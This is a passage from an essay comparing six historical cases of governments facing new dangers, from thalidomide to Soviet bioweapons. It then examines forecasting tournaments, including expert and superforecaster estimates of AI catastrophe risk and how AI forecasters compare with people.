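The FDA's record with another Merrell product suggests that both readings are partly right. In 1960 the same small group of reviewers that stopped thalidomide also approved the company's cholesterol drug MER/29, although one of the agency's own pharmacologists had objected. Some patients developed cataracts, and Merrell turned out to have falsified its animal data.

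The Distillers Company sold thalidomide in Britain from 1958, and several hundred children were born with injuries. The civil service had an excellent reputation, but no official had the job of reviewing medicines before they went on sale, so even able staff at the health ministry had no application to hold up. Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963.

The contrast is good evidence that preparation mattered more than general ability, but the FDA had not prepared specifically for thalidomide. Its reviewers were ready for unsafe medicines of any kind, though few of them were thinking about fetuses. That broad readiness was enough to catch a danger nobody had foreseen.

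The FDA had reasons to tell the story well. According to Asterisk's *Reputation FDA's Version*, the agency had helped draft a drug reform bill that was failing in Congress until *The Washington Post* published an article about Kelsey in July 1962. President Kennedy gave her a medal a few weeks later. After Congress passed the bill that October, companies had to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe.

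### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, so governments had to decide how seriously to take a prediction based on calculations.

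The United States acted fairly quickly on the risk that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that could reasonably be expected to damage the upper atmosphere and endanger people, so the agency did not have to wait for proof. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans. Other uses of CFCs continued to grow, and there was little further progress for several years.

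The first sign of severe damage to the ozone layer came from general atmospheric research that nobody had designed to detect it. The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since the late 1950s, and in 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin used those records to report a large loss each southern spring. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its data-processing software had flagged them as suspect. The Halley record is one of the best examples of general capacity helping with an unforeseen danger, because nobody could have gone back to take thirty years of measurements after discovering that they were needed.

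In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out, which rich countries had to finish by 1996. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, stresses in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that governments agreed to the treaty before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole.

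Historians disagree about why the ozone negotiations succeeded. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit to expert assessments. A large international scientific review in the mid-1980s narrowed the range of claims negotiators could credibly make. After 1987, panels that included engineers from industry worked out which uses of CFCs could be replaced and how soon, and governments tightened the limits as the answers improved.

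Others emphasise economic incentives. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites EPA estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer. The estimated benefit to the United States was about $1.4 trillion even if no other country joined. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits partly because it expected to profit from substitutes.

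These explanations can be combined. Agreement was possible because the benefits outweighed the costs, but officials knew this only because specialists had worked it out. The case does support the commenters under Soares's post who think CFCs were easy to give up. Without an affordable substitute, the same scientists and diplomats might have achieved much less. They also had 13 years between the first warning and the treaty.

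### The year 2000 computer fault

The Y2K fault arose because many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so 2000 would look like 1900. A program that calculated a pension or a maintenance date could give the wrong answer or stop. Kokotajlo offered the repair of this fault as a possible example of government competence.

Programmers had understood the Year 2000 problem for decades, and some large organisations began work early. The US Social Security Administration, which pays state pensions, started in 1989. As 2000 approached, governments set deadlines, published progress reports and pressed private companies to do the same. In 1998 President Clinton appointed John Koskinen to coordinate the American effort. Koskinen had been a manager and a budget official, not a programmer. The federal government spent more than $8 billion, and an official estimate put the cost to the whole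 country at about $100 billion.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had led Y2K work for Deloitte, argued in his 2017 lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that this was because people had found and fixed serious faults in time. Some of the faults they missed did harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received the wrong estimate of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

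The economist John Quiggin disagreed in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), pointing out that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare did not suffer noticeably more than those that had spent heavily. He thought waiting and repairing whatever broke would have been cheaper for most systems.

Few failures appeared even in countries that did little to prepare for the Year 2000 computer bug. Defenders of the larger repair programmes reply that these countries depended less on computers and received repaired software from the same international suppliers as everyone else. Both points are reasonable, but neither fully explains why there were so few failures. Some of the repair work probably prevented serious trouble in banks, power companies and government payments, while much of the rest was probably unnecessary. Nobody can say how much, because no large, computerised country left its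 systems unrepaired for comparison.

If the Y2K success was real, it is the clearest evidence among the six cases that general competence helps. Koskinen had to make people meet a deadline, which he could do without writing code. But Y2K was hardly a novel risk. Its cause was understood, its date was certain, and almost every large organisation already employed people who could do the repairs. An organisation that repaired its own systems also got most of the benefit of that work.

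### Mad cow disease

Britain's general animal health service quickly found the source of a new and fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). Pathologists at the agriculture ministry's Central Veterinary Laboratory identified the disease in November 1986. Within about a year the laboratory's epidemiologist, John Wilesmith, had traced it to feed made from the remains of other animals. The government banned this feed for cattle and sheep in July 1988.

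It was much harder to tell whether people could catch BSE. Sheep had suffered from a similar disease, scrapie, for more than two centuries, and it had never been shown to harm anyone who ate them. Officials hoped BSE would behave the same way. In February 1989 a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood reported that the risk to humans was remote, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. None of the working party's members specialised in this family of diseases.

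On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people. By the time Lord Phillips, a senior judge, published the BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000), more than 80 people, most of them young, had died or were thought to be dying of the human form. The British total later reached 178. More than 170,000 cattle had died of BSE or been destroyed because they had it, and farmers slaughtered many more as a precaution.

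Phillips thought most of the people responsible had acted creditably before March 1996, and he rejected the charge that the agriculture ministry had favoured farmers over consumers. He found the government's precautions sensible but not always prompt or properly enforced. For example, after the government banned animal remains from cattle feed, mills that made it could still use them in feed for pigs and poultry, and small amounts got into the cattle feed. Officials did not realise that less than a gram of infected material could kill a cow, and more than 40,000 animals born after the ban developed the disease.

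Enforcement also suffered because officials did not tell the people who had to carry out the rules about the possible danger to humans. From late 1989, slaughterhouses had to remove the brain, spinal cord and other high-risk parts from meat for human consumption. An inspector who thinks such a rule is a formality has less reason to check every carcass, and in 1995 government vets found pieces of spinal cord still attached. The government was more worried at the time about alarming the public, and Phillips concluded that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake.

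Asking outside experts could cause delay. According to Phillips, the government sometimes sought independent scientific advice when it could have decided faster and better on its own. Just Food, a trade publication, reported that the slow appointment of expert committees had delayed effective action early on. In early 1988, for example, officials proposed destroying sick cattle and compensating their owners, but ministers did not agree until the Southwood working party made the same recommendation that June. A good institution can consult specialists, but consultation can also be a way to put off a decision.

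Contemporary reports placed the blame differently. Nicholson, in *BSE Inquiry out in the open*, blamed flawed science and poor communication. Farrar and Davis (2000), in *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*, attributed the long wait before the announcement to scientists' difficulty in understanding the disease. Better administration could not have removed that uncertainty, but it could have led to cleaner feed mills and more careful slaughterhouses, which would have reduced the harm whether or not anyone knew that people were at risk. According to a summary by the Health Foundation, a health research charity, Phillips recommended reasonable precautions even where a risk to humans seems unlikely.

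### Britain's pandemic plan

Britain entered 2020 with a high international ranking for preparedness. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the country had been "ill prepared" for any catastrophic emergency and had planned for the wrong pandemic.

The only national strategy for a pandemic dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5% of those people would die. For the 67 million people living in Britain in 2020, that meant

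67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

Being well prepared meant being able to cope with deaths on this scale. The strategy held that stopping a new virus from spreading would almost certainly be impossible, so it included little about how to try.

Officials considered new diseases other than influenza, but only as small outbreaks. They based their worst case on SARS, and the 2019 national risk assessment put the likely deaths at 200, compared with 820,000 for influenza. Covid-19 fell between the two. After the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, England set up four two-bed treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases. Contact tracing was routine for such diseases, but Public Health England, the agency responsible, considered a few hundred cases a large outbreak, and no one had planned to trace or test millions of people.

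Several warnings came from the government's own exercises. In February 2016 Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, with 50 cases and about 650 contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including writing a briefing on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and neither document was written. That October more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. Its report said that Britain's plans and capabilities were insufficient for a severe pandemic.

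Ministers responded to Cygnus by creating a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in March 2017. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and its next meeting after that was on 23 January 2020. The government never updated its 2011 strategy. Risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly said that the health department had a contingency plan for SARS, but when Hallett asked for it she received no national plan, and she was not satisfied that one had ever existed. Departments also lost their memory of earlier exercises because ministers and officials changed frequently, according to Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response*.

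South Korea and Taiwan used their experience better. After MERS, South Korea built up isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing. Taiwan made similar preparations after SARS. In early 2020 both could find infected people and isolate their contacts within days. They had prepared for a closely related virus, so this is an example of specific preparation helping with a similar threat. It also shows that an early warning can prompt a government to prepare.

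Some scientists dispute Hallett's diagnosis. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from module 1 of the Covid inquiry*, the statistician Thomas House said the claim "we prepared for flu not COVID" made little sense to him. American officials had considered measures like lockdowns under President George W. Bush and later shelved them, partly because they doubted the measures would work and feared the damage to people's lives. House thought Hallett had been too quick to call the experts' consensus "groupthink" when much of it had turned out to be correct.

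The epidemiologist Christophe Fraser made a different criticism, that the plan was as unfit for influenza as for other viruses because it ignored the possibility of holding back the pandemic until vaccines were ready. Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, also told the Inquiry that assuming the disease could not be stopped was a bigger error than planning for the wrong virus, though he had been responsible for the plan for a year and a half.

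The difference affects how much general competence could have helped. If the mistake was planning for the wrong virus, specific readiness failed to transfer, and it is hard to see how more capable officials could have guessed correctly. Any well-run organisation, however, should be able to avoid leaving an assumption untested for nine years or 12 actions unassigned. The evidence for these failures is stronger, because it comes from documents written before the pandemic and does not depend on whether anyone could have predicted a coronavirus.

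General capacity did help once the pandemic began. The government could borrow enough to pay for support schemes and public services, at a cost now estimated at more than £376 billion. George Osborne, a former finance minister, told the Inquiry that there was no point in a contingency plan that the country could not pay for. Oxford scientists developed a vaccine quickly because they had already been working on one for MERS, funded by a government network set up after Ebola. The ability to borrow was entirely general, while the vaccine depended on both a strong research system and a specific project.

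Senior officials now say they relied too much on plans. Christopher Wormald, who ran the health department's civil service, told Hallett that the department had since turned towards flexible capabilities it could combine to respond to any disease. The capabilities he and his colleagues had in mind, which include laboratories, data and trained staff, would help against many diseases but not against most other emergencies, so the change prepares the department for a larger class of dangers more than it builds general competence. The UK government has also created a single cabinet committee for resilience and says it has strengthened its risk assessment.

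### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of biological weapons. Soon afterwards its leaders secretly expanded the Soviet programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) how the state created Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people.

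Scientific advice helped to bring this about. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that modern biology had military uses. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind after decades of political interference, and a military programme was a way to get money for it. The government had specialists close to the top, listened to them and gave them ample resources, and this left the rest of the world worse off.

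In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security service confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes that later helped to establish what had happened, but they could not publish what they knew at the time, and the Soviet biological weapons programme continued. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections, and other governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible for the accident.

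Writers disagree about how capable the programme was. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that it achieved less than its size suggested, because secrecy and rigid hierarchy kept scientists from sharing what they knew. If she is right, the kind of value-neutral reform that worried Vaintrob would have made Biopreparat more dangerous.

Capable states sometimes give up dangerous weapons. The United States had biological weapons until President Nixon renounced them in 1969, after a review that involved several departments and outside scientists. He thought that they added little to the country's nuclear weapons and that giving them up might discourage other countries from pursuing them. The decision owed something to good deliberation, but it also required little sacrifice, which recalls Sandberg's remark about banning things nobody really wants.

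### Comparing the six cases

| Case | General competence | What specialists knew | Where they worked | Time available | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide (US) | High, but the FDA had few reviewers | Much about unsafe drugs, little about fetal harm | Inside the FDA | 14 months until the German findings | Reviewers could delay approval without proving harm |
| Ozone layer | High in the leading countries | The chemistry, though not at first the cause of the Antarctic hole | Universities, government science agencies and industry | 13 years from theory to treaty | Early legal powers, expert assessments and affordable substitutes |
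| Year 2000 fault | High in the US, mixed elsewhere | The cause and the repair | Computer departments and software firms | About a decade, with a fixed deadline | Owners repaired their systems; how much this prevented is disputed |
| Mad cow disease (UK) | High | Much about cattle, little about the risk to people | The agriculture ministry's laboratory and outside committees | Over 9 years from discovery to announcement | Late rules, poorly enforced |
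| Pandemic plan (UK) | High by reputation | How to contain small outbreaks of related viruses | Health agencies and universities | 17 years after SARS, then a few weeks | Nobody had prepared to stop a large outbreak |
| Soviet biological weapons | High in weapons science, uneven elsewhere | A great deal | Inside the secret programme | About two decades | Leaders wanted the weapons, and outsiders could not check |

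Having the relevant specialists in a general institution cannot explain why some governments did better than others. The successes with thalidomide, ozone and the year 2000 fault all involved such specialists. But in cases that went worse, Britain also had specialists in its agriculture ministry and health agencies, and the Soviet Union had thousands of them. Such an institution may still be necessary, since the British experience with thalidomide suggests that lacking one can be disastrous.

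The successes differ from the British failures largely in what the specialists had the power to do. Kelsey and her colleagues could keep a drug off the market by asking for more evidence. The EPA had legal power over CFCs before anyone had measured the damage, and computer departments could repair their own programs once managers gave them the money. By contrast, ministry scientists who studied BSE had to persuade ministers and then rely on other people to enforce the rules, and experts in outbreak control had no authority to build a national testing system. These cases suggest that specialists are most useful where they can act, or at least block something, before a danger is proven.

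That power does not guarantee a good result. Reviewers at the FDA had it when they approved MER/29. Ovchinnikov had influence and money as well as knowledge, and used them to make the danger worse. A regulator who can stop a dangerous product without proof can also stop a useful one, and that harm is easy to overlook.

The successful governments also mostly did things they already knew how to do. Rejecting an incomplete application, restricting a chemical and enforcing a deadline are ordinary administrative tasks. LawrenceC, commenting on Soares's post, wrote that people in AI policy often take hope from measures for which governments have a standard template. Britain had no such template for lockdown, and officials had to invent the rules within weeks. If this is right, general competence transfers best when someone can turn an unfamiliar danger into a familiar task, which usually takes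 a specialist.

Experience with familiar diseases also misled officials. Scrapie made them more inclined to think that BSE was harmless to humans, and influenza and SARS led them to expect either an unstoppable disease or one that would stay small. Mengesha and colleagues cite Britain's failure to plan for spread by people without symptoms as an example of preparations for one scenario carrying over poorly to others. South Korea's experience is a partial exception. Narrow preparations depend more than broad ones on the next danger resembling the last.

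Overall state competence explains little of the difference between these cases. The United States handled thalidomide well and Britain handled it badly, though both had able governments. Britain later produced the crucial ozone measurements in the same decade that it mishandled BSE. This fits the finding that agencies within a country often differ more than countries do. The six cases cannot show whether general competence is necessary, because none involves a weak state. A government that could not inspect a factory or keep a record of past applications might have failed in all six.

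All six cases are famous, which creates other problems. People remember thalidomide as a triumph for the FDA partly because other countries sold it. If every country had refused it, no one would know what the refusal had prevented, and Kelsey might be remembered as an official who delayed a sleeping pill. Many such successes may have gone unnoticed. Failures are easier to find because they have victims and, in some countries, lead to public inquiries.

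Six cases are also too few to distinguish a real pattern from a coincidence. Leaving out the Soviet programme, where the state created the danger, there were three successes and two failures, counting the year 2000 repair as a success. If three of the five cases share some feature by chance, the probability that they are exactly the three successes is one in ten. Someone who compares the cases on five such features, all unrelated, therefore has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of finding at least one that fits perfectly. The power to act before proof was picked out when the outcomes were already known, so the chance of finding a perfect fit by coincidence may be even higher.

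## Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, many people assign probabilities to the same future events, and the organisers score the answers once the outcomes are known. This avoids a problem with studying past crises, where anyone looking for a pattern already knows how they ended. Researchers have therefore measured forecasting better than any other part of general competence. Some tournaments have also compared skilled generalists with specialists on the specialists' own subjects.

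### The Brier score

Most tournaments use a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, it is

(f − o)²,

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.

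| Question | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the ceasefire last until June? | 80% | 99% | Yes |
| Will the central bank cut rates by March? | 70% | 95% | Yes |
| Will the president resign this year? | 30% | 90% | No |
| Average Brier score | 0.073 | 0.271 | |

In this invented example, the bold forecaster came closer on two of the three questions, but was penalized 0.81 on the third and so scored worse overall than anyone who answered 50% every time.

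The score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster answers q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is smallest when q equals p.

A good score requires both calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, the events they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to the events that do happen. A forecaster who gave the average chance of rain every morning would be well calibrated, but the forecast would be the same every day and so would not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

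### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started a four-year forecasting tournament between university teams. A typical question asked whether a country would leave the eurozone by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the project beat an official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams.

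The project recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions. Some received a course on probability, and some worked in online teams while others worked alone. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers and colleagues found that both training and teamwork improved accuracy. Chang and colleagues (2016) estimated that the training, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of the four years.

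Each year the project also put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in teams together. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues found that they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This large gain reflects both natural ability and the benefit of working alongside other excellent forecasters, so a ministry could not expect the same from training its existing staff. Luck also played a part, since about 30% of superforecasters fell out of the top group the following year.

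The final improvement came from combining forecasts. The project averaged them, giving more weight to people with good records, and then moved the result further from 50%. The last step makes sense because people often know different things. If five people each say 70% for different reasons, their reasons together may justify 85%.

Many people have repeated the claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by the consultancy Arb Research, found that this claim compared the project's best method of combining forecasts with a prediction market that analysts used. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. When Arb compared the project's own prediction market with the analysts' market, the two did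 about equally well. Much of the superforecasters' apparent advantage therefore came from the method of combining forecasts.

The project is still good evidence that forecasting skill transfers between familiar problems, since the same people did well on elections, wars and currencies without being experts in any of them. But nearly all of its roughly 500 questions were about events between one month and one year away, and IARPA had chosen the questions and written the rules for settling them. A government facing a new technology would have to do both itself.

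### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, tried to extend these methods to dangers that could kill a large part of humanity. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological risks.

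Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed their reasoning in teams drawn from their own group, and later in teams that mixed the two groups. The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

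The tournament's organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%, compared with 12% for the median AI expert. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% and 3%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that people look for evidence that supports their existing view when no one is likely to prove them wrong.

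Both groups had reasons to be biased. Many of the experts had chosen their careers because they worried about these dangers, and about 42% had attended an effective altruism event. The superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions where predicting dramatic change was usually wrong.

In a smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute tried harder to find the source of the disagreement. It brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. The groups disagreed much less about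 the next thousand years, for which the sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

### Checking the near-term forecasts

The 2022 tournament also included questions about the next few years, and the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' forecasts on those 38. Three of the questions were about benchmarks, standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems. A fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI reached that level in July 2025.

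| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both were poor forecasts. A forecast of 2.3% for the olympiad result would have a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible, and a forecast of 8.6% would score 0.84.

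The experts' lead in forecasting AI may be due to specialist knowledge, but a simpler explanation is that they may be more optimistic about the technologies they work on. Experts in both AI and climate expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and they were closer to the truth only in AI, where progress was fast. Climate experts expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

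*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the full report, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate of these groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. General skill made up for a lack of subject knowledge on most of these short-range questions.

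However, individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend, which a government could do without hiring forecasters. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or numbers that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

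The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on these short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risks, so the short-term results gave almost no indication of who was right in the larger dispute.

### Newer forecasts about AI

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would correctly solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating"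 AI progress.

The result looks less dramatic in absolute numbers. According to a reader's comment under the post, GPT-5.2 solved five of the test's 15 hard problems. Earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two. A score based on 15 problems can also change a lot by chance. Still, experts had expected that level to take five years, and they erred in the same direction as in 2022.

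AI systems soon came close to another of the panel's forecasts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task would take a skilled person and how often an AI system completes it. When the panel answered a survey in April and May 2026, the best system could complete, 80% of the time, tasks that would take a person about 1.5 hours. Experts thought this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters thought 3.5. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

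Superforecasters have been changing their minds faster than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which draws on the same survey, repeats a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On a scale up to 10, superforecasters raised their average expectation by 0.39 points and experts by 0.20. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than experts do. In 2022, superforecasters were more sceptical than experts.

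The latest round, from May and June 2026, returned to catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. For a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, experts put the chance at 62% and superforecasters at 70%. These fairly similar estimates do not mean that the two groups have settled their dispute over extinction.

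### AI forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts, which could give any government a skilled forecasting team at low cost. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compares them with people on a test called ForecastBench. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, according to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems had scores that FRI could not distinguish statistically from those of superforecasters.

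Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, disputes the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human forecasters made their predictions in 2024 and worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that superforecasters normally rely on. FRI acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment also says in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the questions resolved so far skew towards the shortest time horizons.

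A further objection, which matters more for novel risks, is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and shows forecasters the current market price. Good Judgment notes that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, so it may have done little more than copy them. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August and found that none had reliably beaten the market price, superforecasters included. An AI system that repeats market prices is useful for questions with busy markets, but it would have no price to repeat for a danger that nobody has thought of.

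Live contests avoid some of these problems. They also avoid the risk that a system saw the answers in its training data, which *AI forecasting in 2026* gives as a reason to distrust tests on past events. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a separate Metaculus contest, a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by an average of only 0.26 points per question. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and the new lead is far too small to show that they are still better.

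It is less clear that AI systems can answer the questions a minister would ask, such as how much a licensing rule would reduce the chance of an accident. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that FRI tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse. The essay also calls AI progress an anomaly, because human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it year after year. Forecasters usually do well by starting from how often something has happened in the past and adjusting slightly, but this may work poorly for a technology improving so quickly. Some experts instead see the misses as one large, shared error. Measures of AI ability all tend to rise together, so the record contains fewer independent failures than it seems to.

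### Do better forecasts change decisions?

American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market from 2010 to 2020. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner reported in 2018 that its forecasts were more accurate than the probabilities that readers inferred from the agencies' written analysis. The agencies closed it anyway, and Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed officials to find out why it had not become established. They described largely bureaucratic obstacles. Britain started a similar platform for officials, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. According to *The Economist*, about 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts on it within a year. Those figures do not show whether the forecasts changed any minister's decisions.

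People in the effective altruism movement disagree about whether philanthropists should pay for such work. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, made forecasting a separate grant programme in 2024. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, estimates that the movement has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and argues that this has produced few visible results. The forecaster argues that supporters cannot point to a decision that forecasting demonstrably improved, whereas charities that distribute bed nets can count the lives they save, and thinks people continue because forecasting is an enjoyable game that feels productive.

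In *Comment on “Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it”*, Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of FRI, replied that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards and had advised senior American national security officials, but that he could share few details. His clearest public example is that the 2022 tournament partly inspired Coefficient Giving to fund better AI benchmarks, because participants expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing ones within a few years. Rosenberg admitted that the impact of forecasting had fallen far short of his hopes.

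Confidentiality prevents outsiders from seeing more evidence, so they have to rely on the word of an interested party. A commenter who thinks that superforecasters greatly underestimate the risk of extinction replied that their advice might have made the companies' policies worse. Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform for forecasting the results of social science research, knew of no randomised trial of whether forecasts improve decisions, though she was working on one. She expected that most organisations interested in forecasting would never do anything substantial with it.

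Even keen supporters of forecasting seem to make little use of forecasts. In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a practitioner complains that effective altruist organisations ignore structured forecasting when making their own grants. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in Telling the Future, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than producing them.

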